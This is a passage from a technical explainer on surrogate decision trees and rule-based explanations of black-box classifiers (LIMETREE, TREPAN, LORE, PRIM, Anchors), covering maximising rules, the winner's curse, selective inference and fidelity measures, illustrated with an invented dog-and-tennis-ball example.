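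Another option is to adjust all the splits together after CART has built the tree. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) convert the tree into a small neural network and train it further on the black box's outputs. They tested this on eight tabular data sets with a neural network as the black box, and measured R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. For comparison, CART's tree in the invented example has an R² of 0.84.

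Ordinary trees had a higher R² than linear surrogates on six of the eight data sets. The gap was widest on California house prices (0.890 against 0.297). The trees did worse on the diabetes data (0.562 against 0.886) and on Ames house prices (0.506 against 0.865). One plausible reason is that a tree has to approximate a steady slope with a series of steps. This problem does not arise with masks, where each feature has only two values, but a tree still needs many leaves when many features each add a little to the probability.

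The neural trees beat the ordinary trees on all eight data sets and reached 0.920 on diabetes, although the linear surrogate still did better on Ames. However, their tests are gradual, so an input can go partly left and partly right and reach several leaves to different degrees. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that one can still follow a path and read off a rule. But the number at the end of that path is no longer the average probability for a definite group of inputs, which makes the rule harder to interpret.

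### One tree for several classes

Tree-LIME fits a separate tree to each class. Its trees for "retriever" and "tennis ball" might use different conditions, which would make it hard to see how the two probabilities change together. *LIMETREE*, which Sokol and Flach first circulated in 2020 and published in 2025, fits one tree to the probabilities of several classes. Each leaf gives an average probability for each of those classes, so a single rule can show that covering the ball raises the probability of "retriever" and lowers that of "tennis ball".

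The error now includes a sum over the set C of classes to be explained:

L(f, g) = Σ π(z) · ½ · Σ_c (f_c(z) − g_c(z′))² / Σ π(z)

Here f_c and g_c are the probabilities that the black box and the tree give to class c. The inner sum reaches its maximum of 2 when the black box is certain of one class and the tree is certain of another. The factor ½ therefore keeps L between 0 and 1, so an analyst can use the same kind of limit ε as before. With only one class, the factor is unnecessary and the formula matches the earlier one.

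Because the errors are added together, a split's value is the sum of its reductions for all the classes. Take two classes and two segments, with invented reductions:

| Split on | Reduction for class A | Reduction for class B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| segment 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| segment 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Separate trees would split first on segment 1 for class A and on segment 2 for class B. The joint tree splits first on segment 2 for both. Both classes then share one set of conditions, but class A gets only its second-best first split. An analyst who cares about a single class may therefore need a deeper joint tree to describe that class as well as a separate tree would.

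Sokol and Flach warn that the averages of several classes at one leaf may add up to more than 1 and may need rescaling. This should not happen with ordinary averages. If the black box's probabilities add up to at most 1 for every input, their averages do too, as long as the program uses the same inputs and weights for each class.

The joint tree also saves some fitting time, since LIME fits a separate linear model for each class. In Sokol and Flach's experiments with three classes, the tree was generally faster up to a depth of 20 and about 250 milliseconds slower at a depth of 40. The time spent querying the black box is the same for both methods, because each query returns the probabilities of all classes.

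*LIMETREE* has a variant that replaces the leaf averages after fitting. For each leaf, the program finds the mask that covers the fewest segments and still reaches that leaf, then uses the black box's probability for the resulting picture as the leaf value. In the invented example, the four values change from 0.93, 0.32, 0.25 and 0.06 to 0.96, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Each value is now exactly right for one picture that the analyst can look at, but the total squared error over all eight masks doubles from 0.167 to 0.334 because the new values ignore the other picture at each leaf.

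### Trees fitted to labels

Two well-known methods fit the tree to the black box's labels instead of its probabilities. Craven and Shavlik designed the older one, TREPAN, in the 1990s as a global surrogate for neural networks (*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*). It starts with the network's training inputs and the labels the network gives them.

An ordinary tree has fewer inputs left as it grows, so it chooses its lower splits from little data. TREPAN's main contribution is to make new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and label them with the network. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each split. The same method would suit a probability tree with 20 segments, where a small sample of masks soon runs out. But TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so it can produce combinations that never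 occur in real data.

The program extends the unfinished node with the highest score first. It calculates each score by multiplying the share of inputs that reach the node by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. If 10 per cent of the inputs reach a node and the tree and network disagree on half of them, the node scores 0.05. The program extends it before a node that receives 40 per cent of the inputs with disagreement on a tenth of them, which scores 0.04.

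Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets and limited its trees to 15 internal nodes. They compared it with C4.5, a standard program that fits a tree directly to the correct answers. All figures are percentages measured on inputs held back for testing.

| Data set | TREPAN's fidelity | Network's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart disease | 94.1 | 84.5 | 81.8 | 71.0 |
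| DNA promoters | 85.7 | 90.6 | 87.6 | 84.4 |
| protein-coding DNA | 92.4 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| votes in Congress | 95.9 | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.2 |

The trees that imitated the network were more accurate than those fitted to the correct answers, although the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. On the protein-coding data, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 internal nodes, compared with 155 for C4.5's.

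Part of the saving comes from nodes that combine tests, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold". Renard and colleagues note that readers may struggle with such nodes, particularly with their negation (here, "at most one of the three holds"). A path through these nodes is also not a plain conjunction of single conditions.

LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations) fits a tree to labels in the neighbourhood of one input. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) designed it for tabular data and black boxes with two classes. It creates the neighbourhood with a genetic algorithm, using copies of the input as the first candidates. In each of ten rounds, the algorithm keeps the best candidates, swaps values between some of them and replaces other values at random.

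LORE runs this search twice. One run favours inputs close to the original that get the same label, and the other favours close inputs that get the opposite label. This gives the tree plenty of examples from both sides of the boundary between the classes. In one example from the paper, a black box refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The factual rule is "age at most 25 AND job is clerk AND income at most 900 → refuse". LORE then looks for paths in the tree that lead to approval and keeps those that require the fewest changes, such as raising the income above 900.

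On data about German borrowers, LORE's local trees gave the person being explained the same label as the black box in 92.5 per cent of cases, compared with 88.0 per cent for one global tree. On data about the risk of reoffending, the figures were 94.2 and 90.2 per cent, and the local trees had an average depth of 4.7, compared with 12 for the global tree. LORE's fidelity over the whole neighbourhood was above 0.98 on both data sets, but this was measured on the same generated inputs that LORE had used to fit the tree.

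All these scores count matching labels, and labels leave out much of the information in the probabilities. In the invented example, suppose the label is "retriever" for the three pictures where its probability is above one half, and some other class for the remaining five. A tree fitted to these labels also splits on the ball first. When the ball is visible, no picture has the label "retriever", so that branch stops there and the tree misses the difference between 0.02 and 0.30. When the ball is covered, the head and the coat separate the labels equally well, so the program chooses between them arbitrarily. It may return the rule with the coat and a proportion of 100 per cent, although the average probability is only 0.78.

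A leaf's proportion can also be lower than the average confidence. Suppose the black box gives two pictures at a leaf "retriever" probabilities of 0.98 and 0.48, and gives another class a slightly higher probability for the second picture. The label tree then shows 50 per cent, although the average "retriever" probability is 0.73.

In LORE, the proportion also depends on how LORE generates the neighbourhood. Suppose the black box refuses nine in ten applicants similar to the one being explained. LORE still aims for equal numbers of refusals and approvals, so a leaf might contain ten of each and show 50 per cent. In a random sample of similar applicants, the same leaf might contain about nine refusals for every approval. This does little harm to LORE's own rules, which give only the label, but it means the proportion is not even a reliable frequency of labels among ordinary applicants.

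## Finding the path with the highest probability

After fitting the tree, a program can quickly find the maximising rule for a class c. It picks the leaf with the highest value for that class and collects the conditions on the path from the root to that leaf. Finding the factual rule doesn't require comparing leaves, because it is the path that the explained input takes.

In a tree fitted to masks, the explained input takes the "visible" branch at every test, so its factual rule contains only "visible" conditions. If the path with the highest probability includes a "covered" condition, its rule describes only altered inputs.

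### Two rules for two questions

In the invented example of the dog and the ball, CART's tree of depth 2 gives these rules for "retriever":

- factual rule: ball visible AND head visible → 0.25
- maximising rule: ball covered AND head visible → 0.93

The full photograph does not satisfy the maximising rule. An analyst can use that rule to see what would make the black box give "retriever" its highest probability, but not why it gave this photograph 0.30. The factual rule comes closer to explaining the 0.30, because it groups the photograph with the other picture in which the ball and the head are visible, and both pictures have low probabilities.

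Here the two rules differ only in the state of the ball, so comparing them suggests that the ball lowers the probability. The table of eight probabilities confirms this, because covering only the ball raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.96. In a larger tree, the two paths may differ in five or six conditions, and comparing them doesn't show which conditions matter.

The highest leaf value can also be low. If the analyst requires the ball to stay visible, the highest remaining leaf value for "retriever" is 0.25, and the rule that leads to it is the factual rule. *LIMETREE* allows such constraints. The user fixes some segments as visible or covered, and the program maximises over the rest.

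Growing the tree never lowers its highest leaf value. When CART splits a leaf, the old value is a weighted average of the two new ones, so at least one new value is at least as high as the old one. In the invented example, the highest value is 0.39 with no splits and 0.63, 0.93 and 0.96 at depths 1, 2 and 3. The black box doesn't change, and the deeper trees reach higher values only because their leaves average over fewer pictures.

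### The Labrador behind the tennis ball

Sokol and Flach work through a real case in *LIMETREE*. Their photograph shows a dog with a tennis ball, and they divided it into eight segments. The Inception v3 network gave the complete photograph a probability of 99.28 per cent for "tennis ball", 0.67 per cent for "golden retriever" and 0.04 per cent for "Labrador retriever". They fitted a complete tree, with one leaf for each of the 256 masks, and looked for the path with the highest Labrador probability:

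**x₁=0 AND x₂=0 AND x₃=1 AND x₄=1 AND x₅=1 AND x₆=1 AND x₇=0 AND x₈=0 → 0.98**

Segment 8 contains the ball, and segments 2 and 7 border it and probably include some of its pixels, such as part of its white stripe. Segment 3 is the dog's face. In the linear LIME explanation, segment 1 counted in favour of "golden retriever", which Sokol and Flach tentatively attributed to the dog's long coat. The rule therefore describes a picture in which black patches hide the ball, its surroundings and one part of the dog, while the face stays visible.

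At least one of the three covered segments other than the ball must also have helped keep the Labrador probability down to 0.04 per cent. When only the ball (segment 8) is covered, the network gives "golden retriever" a probability of 97 per cent, which leaves at most 3 per cent for "Labrador retriever". The rule does not identify which of the three matter, because it lists the state of every segment whether or not that segment affects the result.

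Sokol and Flach also used the complete tree to find the "shortest" explanations of "tennis ball", meaning those with the most covered segments. Three pictures with two visible segments qualified:

| Visible segments | Probability of "tennis ball" |
|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 97% |
| 3 and 8 | 92% |
| 1 and 8 | 51% |

The rules behind these simple pictures are as long as the Labrador rule. Each has eight conditions, two for the visible segments and six for the covered ones. The six cannot simply be left out. When segments 2, 3 and 7 are covered and the rest, including 1 and 8, are visible, the network gives "golden retriever" 54 per cent, so "tennis ball" gets at most 46 per cent. The 51 per cent in the last row therefore depends on at least some of the other six segments being covered.

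No picture with a single visible segment qualified, not even the one that shows only the ball. Yet the network gave "tennis ball" a probability of 94 per cent when segments 1 and 8 were covered. Pixels of the ball in neighbouring segments may explain this, but covering segment 8 alone had produced "golden retriever". The result would baffle an analyst who took "segment 8 covered" to mean "no ball in the picture".

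### Lookups and broader searches

Finding the Labrador rule in the complete tree means picking the largest of 256 stored probabilities, which a sorted list would do just as well. The rule covers one mask in 256, or about 0.4 per cent. Its probability of 98 per cent is exact for that masked picture, provided the black box always gives the same output for the same input, but it doesn't apply to the other 255.

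A shallower tree gives broader rules, which can lead to a different answer. Sokol and Flach show a tree of depth 2 for the same photograph. It splits on the ball in segment 8 and then, where the ball is covered, on the face in segment 3. The two breeds are almost equally likely in this tree, and "Labrador retriever" is ahead only where the face is covered, although the face is visible in the best single Labrador picture. With all 256 masks, each leaf of the shallow tree averages 64 pictures, so one unusual picture has little influence on it.

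The analyst can also find the best rule of a chosen length by checking every possible rule. With eight segments, there are 56 ways to choose three of them and 8 ways to set their states, which makes 448 rules with three conditions. Each rule covers 32 masks, and a program can calculate all 448 average probabilities from the 256 stored ones almost instantly. CART can miss the best rule because it chooses each split greedily.

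With 20 segments, there are still only 9,120 rules with three conditions, but more than a million masks. That is too many masks to query, so the analyst has to estimate the averages from a sample.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

A leaf value computed from a sample estimates the average over all masks that satisfy the rule. Some of these estimates are too high and others too low, and the highest one is more likely to be too high, a problem known as the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, describe it as a general problem with picking the best of several candidates, and picking this way also makes the usual measures of uncertainty invalid.

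Suppose a tree has ten leaves whose true values are all 0.60, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.05. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest of the ten estimates averages 0.60 + 1.54 × 0.05 ≈ 0.68, even though each leaf's estimate is right on average.

The error grows with the number of leaves and shrinks with the standard error:

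| Leaves, all with a true value of 0.60 (invented) | Average highest estimate, standard error 0.05 | Average highest estimate, standard error 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many queries per leaf. If one leaf has a much higher probability than the others, it will have the highest estimate in almost every sample, and that estimate will be nearly unbiased. The bias is largest when many leaves have similar probabilities.

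Small leaves are especially likely to have the highest estimated probability by chance. Suppose the probabilities within each leaf have a standard deviation of 0.25. An estimate from 100 masks then has a standard error of 0.025 and almost never exceeds a true value of 0.60 by 0.10 or more. An estimate from four masks has a standard error of 0.125 and exceeds the true value by that much about one time in five.

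The choice of splits adds a further error, because CART looks for splits that separate high probabilities from low ones in the sample. Neufeld, Gao and Witten (2021), in *Tree-Values*, measured how this error affects confidence intervals. They simulated data sets of 200 points with ten features and known true averages, fitted CART trees with up to three levels, and calculated 95 per cent intervals for the average in each region of the tree. The table shows the percentage of intervals that contained the true average.

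| Level in the tree | Ordinary intervals | Separate samples for tree and intervals | Selective intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9 | 91.8 | 95.1 |
| 2 | 64.5 | 92.1 | 95.0 |
| 3 | 71.1 | 92.1 | 95.1 |

Ordinary intervals treat the regions as if someone had chosen them before seeing the data. At the second level, they missed the true average more than a third of the time. This rate covers all regions, so it doesn't measure the extra error from picking the highest leaf.

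### Correcting the estimate

The simplest remedy is to query the black box again. The analyst fixes the winning rule, draws new masks that satisfy it and averages their probabilities. In the invented example with ten equal leaves, the new estimate would average 0.60 instead of 0.68. With a standard deviation of 0.25, 400 new masks give a standard error of about 0.013. If the rule covers only a few dozen masks, the program can query them all, which eliminates sampling error.

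The analyst should not re-estimate several leaves with new queries and then report the highest result, since that would bring the bias back. New queries on the chosen leaf also don't show that it is the best one. Suppose two leaves have true values of 0.70 and 0.68 but estimates of 0.71 and 0.75. The search picks the second leaf, whose estimate is 0.07 too high and whose true value is 0.02 below that of the first. New queries on the second leaf would correct its estimate, but the analyst would still have a leaf that is 0.02 worse than the best.

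*Valuing Winners* (2026) separates these errors and also considers the gap between the highest estimate and the highest true value, which here is 0.07 minus 0.02, or 0.05. For someone who picks one option and keeps it, the error in that option's own estimate is the one that matters. The same is true for a reader of a maximising rule, because the number belongs to that particular path.

An analyst who cannot make new queries, perhaps because the black box's owner limits them, can divide the existing sample in two. The analyst uses the first part to choose the splits and the winning leaf, and the second to estimate that leaf's value. If the analyst instead uses the second part to estimate every leaf's value and then picks the highest, the splits no longer distort the estimates, but the winner's curse remains.

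Dividing the sample leaves less data for both tasks, so the tree is worse and some leaves may receive no masks from the second part. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, this method's intervals covered the true average about 92 per cent of the time instead of 95. They attribute the gap to their target, an average that included the points used to build the tree. The intervals are correct for the average over the held-out points alone.

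Cross-fitting makes better use of the data by swapping the roles of the two parts and averaging the results. The bootstrap instead draws many new samples from the existing one to estimate how far the maximum overshoots, then subtracts that amount. *Valuing Winners* compares the two methods for the larger of two averages. When the true averages are equal or close, cross-fitting reduces the bias most, while the bootstrap correction has the lowest mean squared error. The choice depends on whether the analyst cares more about bias or about the typical size of the error.

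Selective inference uses the whole sample both to grow the tree and to calculate the confidence interval. Neufeld and colleagues ask how different the average in a region could have been while CART still produced that region. This is equivalent to adding the same amount to every outcome in the region, refitting the tree and checking whether the region is still there, but they use formulas instead of refitting. In one of their examples with 100 points, CART still produced the region if its average was below 3.1, between 5.8 and 8.8, or above 14.1. They then calculate the interval from a normal distribution restricted to those values.

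These intervals were correct in the simulations, but they can be extremely wide, especially deep in the tree and when the real differences are small. Bakshi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference with Randomized Regression Trees*, narrow them by adding a little random noise to the score of every possible split. In 500 simulated data sets, their 90 per cent intervals were valid and much narrower than those of Neufeld and colleagues. With the least noise, the trees predicted about as well as ordinary ones. When a variant of dividing the sample reached similar accuracy, its intervals were nearly twice as wide.

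Neither method directly corrects for choosing the rule with the highest probability. Neufeld and colleagues account for the region's presence in the tree, but not for its selection as the highest leaf. Both methods also assume normally distributed outcomes, whereas a black box's probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and often cluster near those limits. Zrnic and Fithian's "zoom correction" does account for choosing the highest candidate. It gives valid intervals for that candidate, even when the candidates' errors are related, and adapts to the amount of selection bias. It would suit a tree whose splits come from a separate sample. For most analysts who can still query the black box, new queries are easier and need fewer assumptions.

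### Minimum coverage and tests for a branch

Requiring a minimum coverage excludes tiny leaves from the search. It also prevents the search from selecting a rule that covers only one picture, which would happen in a complete tree even without sampling error.

SRules combines such a minimum with two other tests. Parrón Verdasco and García-Cuesta (2024), in *An Interpretable Rule Creation Method for Black-Box Models based on Surrogate Trees*, designed it mainly for ensembles, black boxes that combine many small models. It ranks the features by their importance to the black box and builds a tree that tests them in that order. A branch becomes a rule only if it meets three requirements:

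- Each node contains a minimum number of cases, which ranged from 5 to 50 in the experiments.
- A chi-squared test indicates that the branch reflects a real pattern.
- The share of its training cases that belong to the predicted class, called precision, is at least 0.90 or 0.95.

The chi-squared test compares the number O of cases of each kind in each new node with the number E expected from the parent node's proportions. It adds up (O − E)² / E over all kinds and new nodes. Suppose a parent node has 60 cases of one kind and 40 of another, and a split sends 50 cases to each new node. If the split made no difference, each new node should have about 30 and 20. If the counts are instead 40 and 10 in one and 20 and 30 in the other, the sum is 16.7. Chance alone would produce a sum that large less than once in 10,000 splits.

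It is unclear how strict this test is in SRules. The published algorithm keeps a branch if its p-value, the probability of getting a sum at least that large by chance, is below a threshold. But the experiments used thresholds of 0.95 and 0.97, which would let through about 95 per cent of branches with no pattern. The text describes a higher threshold as rejecting more branches, whereas in the published algorithm it would reject fewer. Even a conventional threshold of 0.05 would let through about ten of every 200 branches with no pattern.

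On six data sets and four kinds of ensemble, SRules produced about 11 rules on average, and these covered 60 per cent of the cases. It gives no rule for the rest. When Parrón Verdasco and García-Cuesta applied the method again to the uncovered cases, coverage rose to 73 per cent and the number of rules to about 17. Coverage ranged from 93 per cent for a random forest on divorce data to 18 per cent for another ensemble on a set of heart scans.

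Unlike the surrogate trees described so far, SRules measures precision against the correct labels in the training data. A rule with a precision of 0.95 is right for 95% of the training cases it covers, but the black box may give those cases a probability of 0.60 or 0.99. To adapt the tests to maximising rules, an analyst would have to replace the labels with the black box's probabilities.

### PRIM: trimming a box

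A search for high probabilities does not need a tree. Friedman and Fisher (1999), in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data*, introduced PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method. It looks for a box, meaning a set of limits on some of the features, in which the average outcome is high. With a black box's probabilities as the outcomes, it works as follows:

1. Start with a box that contains all the inputs.
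2. For each numeric feature, consider cutting off a small share of the inputs at the lower or upper end, typically 5 or 10 per cent. Make the one cut that leaves the highest average in the box.
3. Repeat this until the box reaches a minimum coverage.
4. Try to move the edges outwards again, and keep each change that raises the average.

To find another rule, the program sets aside the inputs in the finished box and starts again with the rest.

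PRIM is called "patient" because each cut removes only a small share of the inputs. With cuts of 5 per cent, the box shrinks to a tenth of the inputs after 45 steps, whereas a tree that halves its data needs only four. A poor early cut therefore does less harm in PRIM. Repeated cuts to the same feature merge into one limit, such as "sugar over 80", so the final rule has fewer than 45 conditions.

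Masks take away this advantage. A feature has only two states, so each cut removes every mask with one of them, which is half of the box if the program uses all the masks. In the invented example of the dog and the ball, PRIM makes these cuts:

| Box (invented example) | Average for "retriever" | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| all masks | 0.39 | 100% |
| ball covered | 0.63 | 50% |
| ball covered AND head visible | 0.93 | 25% |
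| ball covered AND head visible AND coat visible | 0.96 | 12.5% |

With a minimum coverage of 25 per cent, PRIM returns the same rule as the tree. This is because, when all masks are present and have equal weight, the split that reduces the squared error most also produces the half with the highest average. PRIM therefore follows the path found by starting at the root of CART's tree and always taking the branch with the higher average.

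That path can miss the best leaf. In an invented example, a black box gives a class a probability of 0.95 when all three segments are covered, 0 when exactly one is visible, and 0.70 when two or three are visible. For any segment, the average is 0.53 if it is visible and 0.41 if it is covered. PRIM therefore keeps the masks in which that segment is visible and ends at 0.70. A complete tree also contains the branch in which the segment is covered, which leads to the 0.95 leaf. PRIM may still be the better choice for tables with many numeric columns, because it takes small steps.

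PRIM also suffers from the winner's curse, because it makes a long series of choices to raise the average. The average in the finished box needs to be checked with new queries, just as a leaf value does.

### Anchors: fixing the precision

PRIM sets a minimum coverage and looks for the highest average. In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin reverse this by setting a minimum precision and looking for the highest coverage. An anchor is a rule that the explained input satisfies and that is enough, nearly always, to keep the black box's label the same. Precision here is the share of altered inputs satisfying the rule that get the same label as the original:

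precision(A) = P(label of z = label of x₀, given that z satisfies A)

The analyst chooses a threshold τ, for example 0.95, and a small probability δ of wrongly accepting a rule that falls short of it. The program then builds the rule from the bottom up:

1. Start with an empty rule, which every altered input satisfies.
2. Make longer candidates by adding one condition that the explained input satisfies.
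3. Draw altered inputs that satisfy each candidate, query the black box and estimate the precision. Spend more queries on candidates that are hard to tell apart.
4. Keep the few candidates with the highest precision and extend them in turn.
5. Once some candidates are precise enough with the required certainty, return the one with the highest coverage.

The method saves many queries by varying how many it uses for each candidate, since a clearly poor candidate needs only a few. It accepts a candidate only if the lower end of its confidence interval reaches the threshold, so a lucky estimate from a handful of queries isn't enough.

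For the invented photograph, suppose again that the label is "retriever" when its probability is above one half, and "tennis ball" in the other five pictures. The original's label is then "tennis ball". The empty rule has a precision of 62.5 per cent, and "head visible" and "coat visible" each have 50 per cent. "Ball visible" has 100 per cent, because no picture with a visible ball gets the label "retriever". The anchor is therefore:

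**ball visible → "tennis ball" (precision 100 per cent, coverage 50 per cent)**

The anchor is a kind of factual rule, and it explains the label of the actual photograph better than the maximising rule does. But it leaves out the classifier's confidence. The probability of "retriever" ranges from 0.02 to 0.30 in the four pictures that the anchor covers, and the anchor would be the same if all four probabilities were 0.49.

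An analyst can apply the same idea to probabilities by dropping the requirement that the original satisfy the rule and looking for the broadest rule whose average probability meets a threshold. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.60 gives "ball covered", which applies to 50 per cent of the pictures. A threshold of 0.90 gives "ball covered AND head visible", which applies to 25 per cent, and 0.95 requires all three conditions, which only one picture satisfies. This search is more useful than one for the maximum if a reader only needs to know when the black box is at least 90 per cent confident on average, because it leaves out the coat condition, which would raise the average by only 0.03.

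## How closely the rule matches the classifier

A rule's average can be correct even if the black box never outputs a probability near it. In the invented example of the dog and the ball, the rule "ball covered AND head covered → 0.32" averages probabilities of 0.60 and 0.04, neither of which is close to 0.32. The rule "ball covered AND head visible → 0.93" averages 0.96 and 0.90, which are both close to 0.93. Both rules come from the same tree, so readers cannot tell from a single fidelity score for that tree which rule to trust.

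### Labels, probabilities and single rules

The simplest measure of fidelity is the share of inputs to which the tree and the black box give the same label. Suppose again that the black box's label is "retriever" when its probability is above one half, and "tennis ball" otherwise. CART's tree of depth 2 matches the black box's label on seven pictures out of eight, or 87.5 per cent. It misses the picture with only the coat visible, because 0.32 is below one half and 0.60 is above it.

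The score is less impressive than it looks, because a tree that always answered "tennis ball" would get 62.5 per cent. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists measuring fidelity separately for each class as a remedy when some classes are much more common than others. In the invented example, the tree agrees with the classifier on all five "tennis ball" pictures but on only two of the three "retriever" pictures.

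Another remedy is to correct for chance agreement. The black box labels three of the eight pictures "retriever" and the tree labels two, so random labels in the same proportions would agree 56.25 per cent of the time. The statistic κ (kappa) rescales the score so that chance agreement counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. Here κ is (0.875 − 0.5625) / (1 − 0.5625) = 0.71. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which looks for simple rules that reproduce neural networks for tables, requires a κ of at least 0.8.

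The same study requires the rule's accuracy to be within 3 percentage points of the network's. That test would be too weak by itself, because two equally accurate models can make errors on different inputs. If each model gets 10 of 100 inputs wrong and they have no errors in common, they agree on only 80 inputs.

Squared error compares the tree's probabilities with the black box's. For the invented tree it averages 0.0209, a typical error of 0.14. The error can be small when the labels differ and large when they match. If the black box outputs 0.51 and the tree 0.49, the labels differ although the gap is only 0.02, whereas 0.99 and 0.55 give the same label despite a gap of 0.44.

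Many programs convert the squared error to R², but they do not all use the same formula. According to R Documentation's *Decision tree surrogate model*, a common tool for the R programming language fits a tree of depth 2 by default and calculates R² for each class as

1 − variance of (f − g) / variance of f

where f is the black box's probability and g the tree's. A variance ignores any constant error, so a surrogate that was 0.10 too high for every input would get a perfect score. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use the sum of squared errors in place of the first variance, which does count a constant error. The two formulas agree for an ordinary regression tree on the inputs used to fit it, because its errors there average zero.

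Neither label agreement nor squared error over the whole tree describes a single rule. For that, an analyst needs the spread of the black box's outputs at the rule's leaf:

| Rule for "retriever" (invented example) | Average | Lowest | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ball covered AND head visible | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| ball covered AND head covered | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
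| ball visible AND head visible | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| ball visible AND head covered | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

When all masks have equal weight, a tree's average squared error is the sum of coverage times variance over its leaves. The variance is the square of the spread, or standard deviation. An inaccurate rule with low coverage therefore barely affects the total. If a rule covers 1 per cent of the masks, and the black box gives half of them 0 and the other half 1, the rule adds only 0.0025 to the average squared error, even though its value of 0.50 is off by 0.50 for every mask it covers.

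The weights affect the score too. If each covered part halves a picture's weight, the invented tree's average squared error falls from 0.0209 to 0.0092, mostly because the two pictures that produced the 0.32 count for less. A tree can therefore have a low weighted error and still match the classifier poorly on heavily altered pictures, which are often the ones that a maximising rule describes.

All these scores compare the surrogate's output with the black box's output, not with actual outcomes. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a linear surrogate that closely matched a neural network's predictions of medical insurance costs, with a score of 0.92, but underperformed at predicting the actual costs. Even if a surrogate misses only a small part of the network's output, that part may contain much of what made the network useful.

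### A leaf value that is exact for one picture

*LIMETREE* comes with two guarantees of perfect fidelity. The first applies to the variant that gives each leaf the black box's probability for the least altered picture in that leaf.

Each leaf has exactly one least altered mask, which covers only the parts that the path requires to be covered. If the map between masks and pictures is one-to-one, that mask gives exactly one picture, and if the black box always gives the same output for the same picture, that picture has exactly one probability. Copying this probability into the leaf makes the tree and the black box agree on that picture. The method works only for leaves. The root and every other node on the path where all parts are visible have the original photograph as their least altered picture, so they would all get the same value.

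In the invented example, each leaf holds two pictures, and the corrected leaf values are 0.96, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Each corrected value lies midway between the classifier's confidences for the leaf's two pictures. It therefore misses each by half the difference between them, and the two squared errors add up to half the square of that difference. A leaf value that matches one picture misses the other by the full difference, so the squared error is exactly twice as large.

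The new values suit questions about what would change the output. The rules with 0.30 and 0.96 now refer to two pictures that differ only in whether the ball is covered, so the difference of 0.66 is exactly the effect of covering it. The difference between the old averages was 0.68.

They suit rules less well. Sokol and Flach include root-to-leaf rules among the explanations for which this guarantee holds, but it holds only if the reader takes each rule as a statement about one picture. The rule "Ball covered AND head covered → 0.60" is exact when the coat is visible. When the coat is covered too, the black box gives 0.04, so the rule is wrong by 0.56. In general, a leaf at depth k in a tree with d segments covers 2ᵈ⁻ᵏ masks, and its value is guaranteed to be exact for only one of them. At depth 2 with eight segments, that is one mask in 64.

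The replacement can also shift all the values in the same direction. Parts that a rule does not mention are always visible in the picture that supplies the rule's value. In the invented example, the unmentioned part is the coat, which raises the probability of "retriever" in all four cases, so the new values are on average 0.10 too high. The formula in R Documentation is unaffected by this shift and would give an R² of 0.75, while the one Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use gives 0.67. In a larger tree, the replacement may change which leaf has the highest value, and therefore the maximising rule.

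### The complete tree

The second guarantee drops the limit on the tree's size. Under the same two conditions, a complete tree reproduces the black box's output for all 2ᵈ masks. Sokol and Flach call this extreme overfitting. Overfitting normally means that a model has memorised its data and will fail on new inputs, but it does no harm within the set of masks because no new masks exist.

The guarantee applies only to one photograph, with one division into segments and one covering colour. A complete tree made with black patches may be wrong about the same photograph with white ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* distinguishes complete fidelity, which holds over the entire feature space, from empirical fidelity, which holds for a finite set of points. In these terms, the complete tree has perfect empirical fidelity for the altered versions of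 one photograph.

Complete fidelity is possible for some classifiers. The same survey describes how Vidal and Schiffer (2020) turned a random forest or similar ensemble into a "born-again tree", the smallest single tree that gives the same output for every possible input. Finding this tree, or even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to an ensemble, is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. The method also starts from the regions that the ensemble's own trees define, so someone who can only query the classifier cannot use it.

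### Experiments on pictures and tables

Sokol and Flach tested both guarantees on three collections of pictures and two tables. They used 1,659 pictures from ImageNet, 9,714 from CIFAR-10 and 9,665 from CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. For each picture, they blacked out segments and queried the classifier on every mask. The tables contained 36 wines with 13 features each and 2,500 patches of forest with 54. For each row, they created 10,000 rows near it and fitted the surrogates to masks based on quartile bins.

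The table shows the weighted average squared error for the class that the black box ranked first. The paper multiplies its results by 100 for images and by 10 for tabular data, but all figures below are multiplied by 100. "Corrected" means that the leaf values come from the least altered masks.

| Data and black box | Linear LIME | Tree at 66% of full depth | Corrected tree | Complete tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
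| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 3.67 | 0.60 | 0.64 (75% depth) | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet 56 | 7.34 | 2.17 | 2.77 (75% depth) | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, RepVGG | 3.33 | 0.59 | 0.66 (75% depth) | 0 |
| Wine, logistic regression | 2.9 | 0.8 | 55.4 (full depth) | 0.7 |
| Forest cover, neural network | 5.9 | 0.6 | 45.6 (full depth) | 0.6 |

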